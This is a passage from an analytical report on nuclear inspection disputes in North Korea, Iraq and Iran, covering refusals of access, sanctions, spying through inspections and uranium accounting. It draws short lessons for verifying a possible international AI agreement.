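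Assad's government would probably have refused a special inspection, so demanding one might not have led inspectors to the uranium any sooner. But it would have forced the Board to respond to an open refusal, which Syria was able to avoid during years of polite requests. The Board took seven weeks to go from request to a finding of breach in North Korea, but almost four years after the bombing to reach a finding in Syria. The fuel presumably sat unmonitored through a civil war.

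### Did the demand cause the crisis?

The case against the IAEA's demand is that it led North Korea to withdraw access the inspectors already had. North Korea had admitted six teams, let them sample its waste and shown them places it had not declared. Within five weeks of the formal request, it was leaving the treaty, and its statement named the Board's resolution as a reason. The agency then lost most of its routine access, including the chance to examine the reactor fuel, and by June 1994 Carter was worried about a war.

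But the same statement gave at least as much space to Team Spirit, which resumed in the same weeks, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the inspection demand. North Korea had also begun hiding the sites before the agency made that demand. Blix dated the landscaping of the outdoor site to the autumn of 1992, and an American official told Albright that the North Koreans had camouflaged both sites shortly before inspections began. A government that buries its waste stores is already limiting what inspectors can learn, even if it cooperates at the declared buildings. If the agency had dropped its demand, it would have kept its visits without resolving whether a bomb's worth of plutonium was missing.

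The demand can also be read as exposing the cheating while there was still time for a deal. Albright thought the small reactor could make enough plutonium for about one weapon a year, so the eight-year freeze prevented perhaps eight weapons' worth from that reactor alone. Two larger reactors under construction would have raised capacity more than tenfold, but North Korea never finished them. The fuel unloaded in 1994 also stayed in storage, monitored by the agency, until the end of 2002.

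This is the stronger reading, but it gives the demand too much credit. The special inspection never took place, so the agency showed that North Korea's declaration was false without learning how far it was from the truth. The prospect of sanctions and an offer of reactors and oil brought North Korea to terms, and the IAEA could supply none of these. The freeze covered the known plutonium plants while North Korea, by the American account, was working on uranium elsewhere. The evidence justified the demand, and the agency had tried gentler requests for months. The demand's weakness was that neither the agency nor the Security Council had prepared a response to a withdrawal, a step that Iran has since threatened as well.

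Members of an AI agreement will probably want the right to leave it too. What should the agreement require when a state answers an inspection request with notice of withdrawal?

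## Iraq under compulsory inspection, 1991 to 2003

The UN Security Council imposed inspectors on Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991, so Iraq could not get rid of them by leaving a treaty, as North Korea had tried to. Refusing them was also more dangerous, because the Council had cut off most of Iraq's trade and the United States and Britain were prepared to bomb the country. Iraq still kept inspectors out of particular buildings for hours or weeks, and out of the whole country for almost four years. When a US-led coalition invaded in 2003, partly to remove Iraq's banned weapons, it found no stockpiles of them.

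### The terms of the ceasefire

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and anything it could use to make nuclear weapons. Iraq had 15 days to declare these items. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect the chemical, biological and missile sites, and the IAEA would inspect the nuclear ones. Inspectors could visit the declared sites and any others UNSCOM chose.

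Even this order involved a kind of consent, because the formal ceasefire took effect only when Iraq notified the UN that it accepted the terms. Iraq did so on 6 April 1991, while foreign troops were still on its territory.

Sanctions were the Council's main means of pressing Iraq to comply. The Council had stopped nearly all trade with Iraq after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, and Resolution 687 set two tests for lifting the bans. The ban on buying Iraqi goods, including oil, would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Every 60 days, the Council would review the limits on selling goods to Iraq in light of the government's "policies and practices", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any conduct. The sanctions had no expiry date, unlike the Council's later authority for aid convoys into Syria. They continued until the Council agreed to lift them, and the United States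 or Britain could veto that.

Before the war, Iraq imported about 70% of its food, medicine and farm chemicals, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on Saddam Hussein's recorded meetings with his advisers. The resolution exempted medicine and eased the rules for food, but Iraq could not sell oil to pay for them. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) concludes that the sanctions deepened a humanitarian crisis and punished civilians for the acts of a regime they could hardly influence.

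### Four days in a car park

In September 1991 an IAEA team in Baghdad found a large collection of documents on Iraq's nuclear weapons program. Iraqi officials took some of them back. When the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, the Iraqis would not let them leave with it, and the team spent four days in the site's car park. According to the chronology in the United Nations' *UNSCOM*, Iraq let them go with the documents after the president of the Security Council threatened enforcement action by its members.

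The following July, Iraq kept an UNSCOM team out of the Ministry of Agriculture for more than three weeks. UNSCOM had reliable information that the ministry held archives on banned weapons. The Council declared the refusal a material breach of the ceasefire resolution, and the inspectors eventually got in, but evidence suggested that someone had already removed material from the building. The inspectors had lost nothing during the car park standoff because they had the documents under their own guard.

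Force sometimes restored access too. In January 1993 Iraq barred UNSCOM's aircraft, and American, British and French planes bombed sites in southern Iraq. Iraq then allowed the flights again. The raids were also a response to Iraqi incursions into the demilitarised zone on the Kuwaiti border.

### The presidential sites

By 1996 UNSCOM was investigating how Iraq hid evidence of its weapons programs, which led inspectors to the security services that protected Saddam. In June 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, agreed with Iraq on special procedures for inspecting "sensitive" sites. In the autumn of 1997 Iraq turned inspectors away from three sites it called presidential and expelled UNSCOM's American staff for a week. By January 1998 it had put eight presidential sites off limits.

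The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, flew to Baghdad in February and signed a memorandum with Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz. Annan sent the Council the text in his *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General*. Iraq promised inspectors "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access". In the same paragraph, UNSCOM promised to respect Iraq's "legitimate concerns" about "national security, sovereignty and dignity". Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors at the eight sites, and this was an improvised form of managed access. Annan also promised to raise the lifting of sanctions with the Council, but he could not guarantee that it would agree.

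The visits ran from 26 March to 2 April, with 20 diplomats and about 71 inspectors. *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) includes a report by Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, who led the inspectors. They went through about 1,000 buildings in eight days, so they could spend only a short time in each. Iraqi escorts often outnumbered them by five to one inside the buildings. Iraq had known for over a month that they were coming. Outside Baghdad the inspectors found no documents or computers, and most of the buildings were empty. Iraqi officials said they had cleared the sites because they expected an air strike. This explanation was plausible, but it also suited Iraq.

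Duelfer wrote that his team had come to survey the sites and did not search them for weapons. The team found none, and an Iraqi statement published by the Acronym Institute, which follows disarmament, said the result was "zero" because the allegations were false.

Two disputes during the visits showed how fragile the arrangement was. In the first, Iraq objected to aerial photographs of the sites and bypassed Duelfer to appeal to Annan. Annan backed the inspectors, but Duelfer worried that Iraq would go on appealing to the Secretary-General whenever it disliked an inspector's decision. The second dispute was about how long access would last. Duelfer wanted 24 hours' notice if Iraq changed a site's boundaries. The Iraqi oil minister, Amer Rashid, refused to put this in writing because it would imply that inspectors could keep coming back. The memorandum provided for "initial and subsequent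 entries", which Iraq took to mean a limited series of visits and UNSCOM took to mean indefinite access. This vague wording had made an agreement possible in February, but it left unresolved the main question of whether access would end.

### How the inspectors left

On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped the inspections that looked for old weapons, and on 31 October it also stopped routine monitoring. UNSCOM withdrew its staff on 11 November. Iraq relented three days later, after the United States and Britain threatened to attack. The inspectors returned on 17 November but stayed only four weeks.

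Those weeks went better than their ending suggests. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1999), which contains UNSCOM's own account, reports that the missile monitors met no refusals after their return, though Iraq had earlier refused to give them test data or let them take photographs. Another team checked the tags on 249 missiles and found no forbidden changes. Inspections into past programmes met more resistance. Iraq answered most requests for documents by saying that they had never existed, could not be found or were irrelevant. It withheld an air force record of chemical munitions used in the war with Iran, which its officials had seized from a chief inspector in July. On 9 December officials at one site asked for a formal letter explaining what the team was looking for. The next day they held up a team for 45 minutes at another site, which the inspectors then found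 had been deliberately emptied.

Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus, reported on 15 December that Iraq had not given the full cooperation it promised. That evening he told the Council's president that he was withdrawing his staff. American and British forces began four days of air strikes on 16 December. Critics accused Butler of writing what Washington wanted. He replied that the report "danced to no one's tune", according to the Acronym Institute. The incidents support his conclusion, but full cooperation was a demanding standard, and someone who read only the missile findings might have judged Iraq differently.

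Butler withdrew the inspectors in December for their safety. Iraq had ended their work but had not expelled them, although *Sanctions with Inspectors* describes Saddam as having kicked them out. Iraq then refused to let them return and, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, would discuss monitoring only after the Council lifted sanctions. The bombing was meant to punish Iraq for limiting inspectors' access, but it ended what access they still had.

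### What the inspectors achieved

UNSCOM supervised the destruction of large quantities of chemical weapons between 1992 and 1994, and the destruction of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main plant for making biological warfare agents, in 1996. By 1997 it could account for 817 of the 819 missiles that Iraq had imported. For most of them, inspectors had to establish what Iraq had already done with them. According to figures from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq had used up 686 in wars, training and tests, and UNSCOM supervised the destruction of only 48. Iraq had destroyed the other 83 by itself in 1991, and the inspectors had to confirm that afterwards.

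The biological programme was the hardest to uncover. Iraq denied in 1991 that it had one, and later admitted only to defensive research. According to the United Nations chronology, Iraq conceded on 1 July 1995 that the programme had been offensive because UNSCOM's evidence had become irrefutable. Five weeks later Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had put biological agents into weapons. Officials locked boxes of papers in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there, so that he would take the blame for hiding them.

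US Vice President Dick Cheney later cited the case as a reminder that defectors often reveal more than inspections do. He had a point about the weapons, but Iraq had admitted the offensive programme before Kamil defected.

In March 1999 a UN panel judged that inspectors had eliminated "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes, Springer reported in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly assessing their own organisations' work, but later events proved them right. The panel also found critical gaps in knowledge of the biological programme. Sellström, a former UNSCOM chief inspector, explains in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* why UNSCOM could never close such gaps. A handful of missiles filled with nerve agent or dried anthrax would have threatened Iraq's neighbours, and no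 team of inspectors could rule out so small a number in a country the size of Iraq.

### American spying through UNSCOM

UNSCOM had no spies or satellites and relied on governments for intelligence, as UN resolutions encouraged it to. In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that, at UNSCOM's request, it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded radio messages of Saddam's security services. Arms Control Today reported that the United States gave UNSCOM the parts about weapons and kept the rest. Press reports said the material had also helped the United States target the regime in the December 1998 bombing. American officials argued that Iraq was to blame because the same organisations guarded both Saddam and the weapons.

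A second operation is harder to defend. In 1996 American technicians set up equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. Officials told The Washington Post that the technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment to pick up microwave traffic between Iraqi commanders and their units. As Springer notes, this had nothing to do with banned weapons, and UNSCOM did not know about it. The White House declined to comment directly, and Annan, Butler and Ekeus denied knowing about it. TIME reported that an operative from the Pentagon's intelligence agency had also entered Iraq as a member of an UNSCOM team in March 1998, the month the visits to the presidential sites began.

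These reports change how Iraq's earlier complaints look. In 1997 it had demanded that the American inspectors leave and that UNSCOM stop using an American spy plane. At the presidential sites it objected to satellite positioning equipment, aerial photographs and detailed sketches of buildings, all of which would help someone planning an air strike. When Iraqi officials worried about where the information would go, the inspectors assured them, probably sincerely, that it was totally safe with UNSCOM. An Iraqi ambassador said in The Irish Times' *UN must \`act firmly' on US spy charges* that the revelations proved that his country's grievances were justified.

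American spying through the inspections justified some of Iraq's refusals, but not all of them. Iraq had been blocking inspectors and hiding documents since 1991, years before the spying with hidden antennas began, and its officials had lied about the biological programme for unrelated reasons. From 1996, however, Iraqi officers had reason to believe that inspections helped the United States to find and kill Saddam. A UN panel recommended that future inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, rather than experts on loan from governments. Iran later accused the IAEA of leaking information to Iran's enemies, and the Iraqi precedent made that charge easier to believe.

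### UNMOVIC and the invasion

In 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, UNMOVIC. Iraq did not admit it until November 2002, after the Council had passed Resolution 1441 and while the United States was openly preparing for war. Fear of an invasion is the most likely reason for the change. *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that threats fail when the target expects punishment whatever it does, but concedes that its theory cannot explain Iraq's decision to admit inspectors.

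Hans Blix, who had run the IAEA during the North Korean crisis, led UNMOVIC and recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and produce people to interview. The inspectors' main discovery was missiles that exceeded their permitted range by up to 30 kilometres, which the inspectors began dismantling. But the American army had a different timetable, and the Pentagon warned early in 2003 that its troops could not stay in the region at high readiness through the summer heat. President George W. Bush had also told an interviewer in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go. When Blix went to Baghdad in February 2003 to ask for more openness, an Iraqi official told him, "You cannot help us, because this war is going to happen."

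The invasion began in March 2003. David Kay, who had led inspectors in Iraq in 1991, took charge of the American search for weapons and reported in October that he had found none. American troops later recovered several thousand chemical munitions from the 1980s but found no usable arsenal or active programme. In 2005 a US government commission concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons.

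### Why obstruct with nothing to hide?

Iraq secretly destroyed its remaining weapons in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, and destroyed many of the records too. It apparently expected a short inspection that would find nothing, but it spent the next decade unable to prove that it had destroyed the weapons.

The best-known explanation for Iraq's behaviour afterwards is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. This makes strategic sense, since he had fought Iran for eight years. But *Sanctions with Inspectors* found no new evidence for it in the captured Iraqi records, though they contain a great deal about sanctions.

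Concern for Saddam's safety better explains the later refusals. The security units that had hidden weapons also protected him, so investigating how they hid weapons would also expose how they guarded him. In June 1996 Iraqi intelligence broke up a CIA-backed coup attempt, according to The Village Voice's *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*. That same month, Iraq turned UNSCOM teams away from sites connected with hiding weapons. Saddam would have had reason to refuse them even if Iraq had never had chemical weapons.

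The recordings best support a third explanation, that Iraqi leaders stopped believing sanctions would ever end. In August 1991 Saddam was complaining that he had given up his weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In November 1993 Iraq accepted permanent monitoring, which it had resisted for two years, but the sanctions stayed in place. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that they should end once Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to seek Saddam's removal. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Ekéus later agreed that his strategy depended on a credible promise of sanctions relief, which no American leader was in a political position to make.

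France and Russia wanted to lift the sanctions in steps, as Iraq complied. That would have given Iraq a reason to keep complying, and inspections probably could not have kept working without some such incentive. But the American position was defensible at the time. In 1993 Al-Hakam was still standing and Iraq still denied ever having had an offensive biological programme. If the Council had lifted all the sanctions then, it would have rewarded a false declaration.

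*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) describes how new admissions made sanctions relief less likely, because they showed that Iraq had lied, while continued denial also kept the sanctions in place. Iraq's large disclosures after Kamil's defection were a real attempt to come clean, according to a later CIA assessment, but they convinced Western analysts that Iraq was a skilled deceiver with more to hide. Some Iraqi officials also kept behaving suspiciously after Saddam ordered them to cooperate, apparently because they feared his reaction to whatever they disclosed.

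### What a refusal proves

How much a refusal should raise suspicion depends on how often compliant states also refuse. Suppose that, before inspectors request access, there is a 30% chance that a state is violating its obligations, and that 80% of violators and 40% of compliant states would refuse. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Iraq or any other case.

Out of 100 such states, 30 are violators and 24 of those refuse. The other 70 are compliant, and 28 of those refuse. Of the 52 refusals, 24 come from violators, so the chance that a state which refuses is a violator is

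24 / (24 + 28) ≈ 46%.

The refusal has raised the chance of a violation from 30% to 46%, so the state is still slightly more likely than not to be honest. With the same figures, a state that agrees to the visit has about a 13% chance of being a violator even before an inspection, since 6 of the 48 states that agree are violators.

The 40% figure, the share of honest states that refuse a visit, matters most. If honest states had so little to fear that only 5% refused, a refusal would raise the chance of a violation to 87%. Protecting a state's legitimate secrets during inspections therefore makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation, while abusing inspections for spying weakens that evidence. After 1996 Iraq had good reasons to keep inspectors away from Saddam's guards, whether or not it had weapons, so its refusals at the palaces were weaker evidence than they seemed.

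The result also depends on the starting estimate. Western governments had repeatedly caught Iraq lying, and someone who started at 80% would, on the same assumptions, reach 89% after one refusal. A second refusal would raise the estimate further only if it had a separate cause. If Saddam Hussein closed eight palaces out of the same fear, the eight refusals are closer to one piece of evidence than to eight.

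A government that refuses inspectors access to a data centre may be hiding a forbidden training run, or it may be protecting military work and trade secrets that the agreement allows it to withhold. The other parties have to decide how to interpret the refusal when either explanation is possible.

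## Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency, 2003 to 2026

Iran may be refusing to admit inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites because it is hiding uranium that is close to weapons grade, or because it fears that their findings will help the United States and Israel pick their next targets. But the IAEA had been losing access in Iran for years before the bombing began in June 2025, so the bombing can't explain all the gaps in the agency's knowledge.

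Most of the dispute is about enrichment. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at high speed. The reactor at Bushehr runs on fuel enriched to 4.5%, while a weapon needs about 90%.

### Access that Iran gave voluntarily

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz without telling the IAEA. After talks with Britain, France and Germany, Iran signed the Additional Protocol, an optional addition to a state's safeguards agreement, in December 2003. The protocol requires the state to report more of its nuclear work, including centrifuge manufacturing, and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice.

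Iran applied the Additional Protocol without ratifying it, which made it easy to abandon. Iran stopped applying it in February 2006, when the Board of Governors reported the country to the UN Security Council. Inspectors could still check the plants Iran had declared, but they lost their best means of finding undeclared ones.

The nuclear deal of July 2015 gave the agency its widest access. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran applied the protocol again, and the agency could also monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

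The deal set a timetable for handling refusals. If Iran objected to a visit to an undeclared site, it and the agency had 14 days to find a solution. A commission of the eight parties then had seven days to decide what Iran must do, by five votes if they could not agree, and Iran had three days to do it. The five Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China if they agreed among themselves. Critics thought 24 days gave Iran too much time to clean up a building, but the ordinary safeguards agreement sets no time limit.

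The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the enrichment limits a year later, though it let inspectors keep most of their access until 2021.

### Cuts before the bombing

Iran's parliament ordered the next cut in monitoring in December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, for which Iran blamed Israel. On 23 February 2021 Iran suspended the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring under the 2015 deal. It also stopped applying modified Code 3.1, which required Iran to give the agency the design of a new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. The older rule required this only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. The agency maintains that Iran had no right to drop the newer rule on its own.

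Cameras in the centrifuge workshops kept recording, but Iran withheld the footage from the agency and promised to release it if the United States lifted its sanctions. In June 2021, saboteurs damaged a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran. Iran removed the cameras there and refused for months to let the agency replace them. Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras. In September, Grossi told the Board that the agency's confidence in its record "had been declining over time", in a statement quoted by Crisis Group.

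In June 2022, after the Board criticised Iran over traces of uranium at undeclared sites, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras. Even the old recordings could not have shown how many centrifuges Iran made after the cameras were removed. In September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors, about a third of the agency's most experienced team for Iran, including enrichment specialists. This was lawful, and the agency could still enter the same buildings, but with less expertise.

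Inspectors still visited the main enrichment plants regularly. In November 2024, Grossi toured Natanz and Fordow, which was built under a mountain. The IAEA (2024) said both plants were under "regular inspections".

On 12 June 2025 the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places. In a joint statement introducing the resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, France, Germany, the UK and the United States (2025) said that critical questions had been open for more than six years. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and agreed to an immediate visit, which the inspectors planned for 13 June.

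### The strikes and the Cairo agreement

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the inspectors cancelled the visit. American aircraft joined the campaign on 22 June and attacked three nuclear sites, and the campaign ended on 24 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the bombing began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its staff for safety.

On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Grossi had told the Board on the first day of the attacks that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wanted him to condemn the attackers. After the law was signed, he said Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Iran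 has stayed in the NPT, unlike North Korea, so the agreement still binds it.

Britain, France and Germany had one strong means of pressure left, which was to restore the Security Council's sanctions on Iran. Under the resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal, if a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously in breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a Western veto could bring the sanctions back, whereas a Russian veto had ended the UN's access over aid to Syria. But this power was about to expire, because the resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), ended in October 2025, ten years after the parties adopted the deal.

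The three governments complained in late August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 9 September, during the 30-day period, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would work at all of Iran's declared sites, including the bombed ones. Iran would report on the condition of the bombed plants and their nuclear material. World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation* quotes Grossi as saying that Iran would first follow its new internal procedures, and that technical staff would then review the approach to each site.

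The European governments thought Iran had done too little, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran declared the Cairo agreement void but did not formally tell the agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution asking for regular reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement the same day. Araghchi said the Western powers had "killed" it, Iran International reported.

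The threat of sanctions had probably helped persuade Iran to sign, but imposing them gave Iran a reason to stop cooperating. If the Europeans' power to impose sanctions had not been about to expire, they could have waited to see whether Iran kept its promises.

### Which sites the inspectors saw

Iran still admitted inspectors to some facilities after June 2025. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), 13 of Iran's 22 declared facilities escaped the June bombing. By mid-November 2025 inspectors had visited seven of them, the three units at Bushehr and four facilities in Tehran. Iran admitted them to four more by the end of January 2026 and to a waste store at Karaj on 15 February. The only one of the 13 they had not visited was an unfinished power plant that contains no nuclear material. This account contradicts the Associated Press' *Iran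 tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), which states that Bushehr was the only facility inspected since "last June", apparently meaning June 2025.

Iran had therefore admitted inspectors to twelve of the thirteen undamaged facilities and to none of the other nine. Those nine were the new plant at Isfahan and the eight facilities that the agency knew the bombing had affected.

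Iran also responded differently to requests to visit the two groups of sites. When the agency asked in late January to visit the Karaj store and a smaller location in Tehran, Iran said the request was "under consideration" and opened both within two weeks. For the bombed sites, it insisted that the threat of attack end first. The agency replied that Iran could not make its cooperation depend on this, and offered to begin by examining the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran. Iran had not accepted that offer when the next war began.

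Grossi attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and the two sides scheduled technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The agency stopped all its inspections there. Since then its inspectors have visited only Bushehr, in early June and mid-September 2026. The Associated Press statement is therefore correct for this later period.

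In June the United States and Iran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi expected inspections to resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Inspections did not resume at the bombed sites, and by November the talks were deadlocked.

### Continuity of knowledge and 440.9 kilograms of uranium

Inspectors measure a stock of uranium by weighing the containers and sampling their contents. Continuity of knowledge, the record kept by seals and cameras, lets them rely on that measurement at later visits. Without that record, the measurement shows only what was there on the day it was taken.

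The last reliable figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium dates from 13 June 2025. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) puts the stock on that day at 440.9 kg, enriched up to 60%. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the remaining 8 kg, partly from Iran's operating records. It aims to check such material every month, because a state could turn it into the core of a bomb within weeks. By the end of November 2026, the agency had missed about seventeen monthly checks in a row.

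The agency's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. At 60%, Iran's stock contains at most

0.6 × 440.9 ≈ 265 kg

of uranium-235. Dividing by 25 gives about ten weapons, if Iran enriched the material further, which is also the figure Grossi has used in public.

The stock is also small enough to move. Iran stored it as uranium hexafluoride, a solid at room temperature. All of it would fill about 130 litres, less than a bathtub, although Iran would have to spread it over many containers. Satellites cannot follow objects of that size. In February 2026 the agency reported regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but satellite images could not show what the vehicles carried. The agency and Western governments believe most of the stock survived the bombing, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report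 says Iran must allow inspections*.

If Iran let the inspectors back in, they could measure the uranium again. The gap would matter little if they found all of it, but after a bombing they may not. If they found 90%, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, just over the yardstick for one weapon. The inspectors would then have to work out whether the missing uranium was under the rubble or Iran had taken it.

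The agency has not been able to monitor Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran has made. Counting the machines that Iran chooses to show would not repair this record, because it would not reveal any that Iran keeps elsewhere. This makes the missing uranium more worrying, because uranium enriched to 60% has already had most of the work needed to reach 90%, and a small hidden plant could finish it.

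No inspector has ever seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but a senior diplomat calls its whereabouts unknown. Iran said in February that the plant had also been attacked, which the agency cannot confirm.

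Two separate events produced this gap. Iran had stopped applying modified Code 3.1, under which the agency should have received the design when Iran decided to build the plant. Inspectors would then have learned the plant's location on the visit planned for 13 June, but the bombing prevented the visit.

### Positions in November 2026

Iran told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was making "persistent, explicit, and public threats" to attack its nuclear facilities. It also said it was committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed. Murphy reported that, at the Board's meeting on 19 November, Iran asked whether the demand for immediate inspections was "anything other than an attempt to gather intelligence for a renewed attack". Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according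 to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. It saw the offer as preparation for more attacks and sabotage, and urged the agency to keep what it learned confidential.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of a "stonewalling strategy". They said that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out of the bombed sites and that the inspectors had long been ready to return. In their September statement, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four countries acknowledged that safety concerns had affected the inspections but called safeguards obligations "not negotiable". The agency said it could resume work at short notice and encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the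 inspectors' return.

The Western governments have the better legal case because Iran's safeguards agreement is still in force and requires Iran to report on the bombed facilities. But their point about technical obstacles does not answer Iran's main objection, which is that inspectors may gather information that leads to another strike, even if they can enter a damaged tunnel safely.

An honest inspection report would show which parts of a plant had survived and where the uranium was, and it would go to a Board on which the United States sits. Inspectors would not have to be spies, as some were in Iraq, for the United States to learn this. The agency's confidentiality rules offer limited protection, since Reuters and the Associated Press both quoted its confidential report of 13 November on the day it went to member states.

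Iranian officials have named different conditions for readmitting the inspectors. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 29 November the head of Iran's atomic organisation, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the agency must first condemn the attacks. *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Eslami did not object to inspectors returning to every site as before the war, and called their exclusion a wartime security measure. Even if the agency condemned the attacks, Iran might still keep the inspectors out, because only Washington could end the American threats.

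The Security Council has not broken the deadlock either. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. China, Russia and Niger voted against. The agency's Statute required this step after the June 2025 finding, but the Board had waited fifteen months to give Iran time to cooperate. At a Council meeting on 27 October, Grossi asked Iran to grant access. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that many saw the referral as largely symbolic, because China and Russia can veto any sanctions.

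A new order might not have added much. The resolutions that returned with the sanctions already require Iran to give the agency the access it asks for, and Iran considers their return "null and void".

### Did the bombing remove the incentive to admit inspectors?

The sequence of events supports Iran's argument. Inspectors regularly visited Natanz and Fordow until 13 June 2025 and had checked almost all of the uranium enriched to 60%, but they have not returned to either plant since. Inspection did not protect the plants from attack, and bombs hit Isfahan on the day inspectors were due there. The next attack came in February 2026, two days after talks that Grossi attended. An Iranian official who had argued for openness would have found it hard to win that argument again.

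Iran had been cutting inspectors' access for years before anyone bombed its nuclear plants. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol twice, removed cameras and rejected inspectors. Several cuts, including those of 2006 and 2022, followed criticism by the IAEA's Board, and so did the formal end of the Cairo agreement. Iran was evidently using access to bargain and retaliate well before it could cite the bombing as a reason to refuse inspections.

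Both arguments are partly right, because they explain different losses. The earlier cuts mostly affected access beyond Iran's basic safeguards agreement, such as inspections under the protocol and monitoring of centrifuge workshops, so the agency can't count the centrifuges or search properly for undeclared sites. But routine checks on declared uranium continued. Iran stopped those checks at the bombed sites only after the attacks, so the agency did not lose track of the 440.9 kg until the war.

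Bushehr shows that an attack does not by itself rule out inspection. Iran reported four attacks on the site in March and April 2026, and satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. Iran still admitted inspectors in June, probably because the reactor's location and contents are widely known and an attacker would learn almost nothing from a visit. Inspectors at the bombed enrichment sites, by contrast, might learn what the attackers most want to know.

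That would also be the best reason to keep inspectors out if Iran wanted to hide uranium for a weapon. Iran may have a third motive. The United States wants it to give up the stock, and Iran has more to bargain with while nobody else knows how much is left. The pattern of visits fits all three explanations, so it does not show which is right.

The agency might learn more about Iran's motives by asking only how much of each kind of uranium remains, not where it is. An attacker could do little with those amounts, so refusing to give them would point more towards concealment or bargaining than towards fear of another strike. Iran has not provided even a basic report, which weakens its claim that security is its only reason for refusing but doesn't show that it is building a bomb.

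Bombing the sites also left the countries that did it with less reliable information about Iran's uranium. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which probably set Iran's programme back. But the agency, which had verified all but 8 kg of Iran's most dangerous uranium before the attacks, could not verify any of it afterwards.

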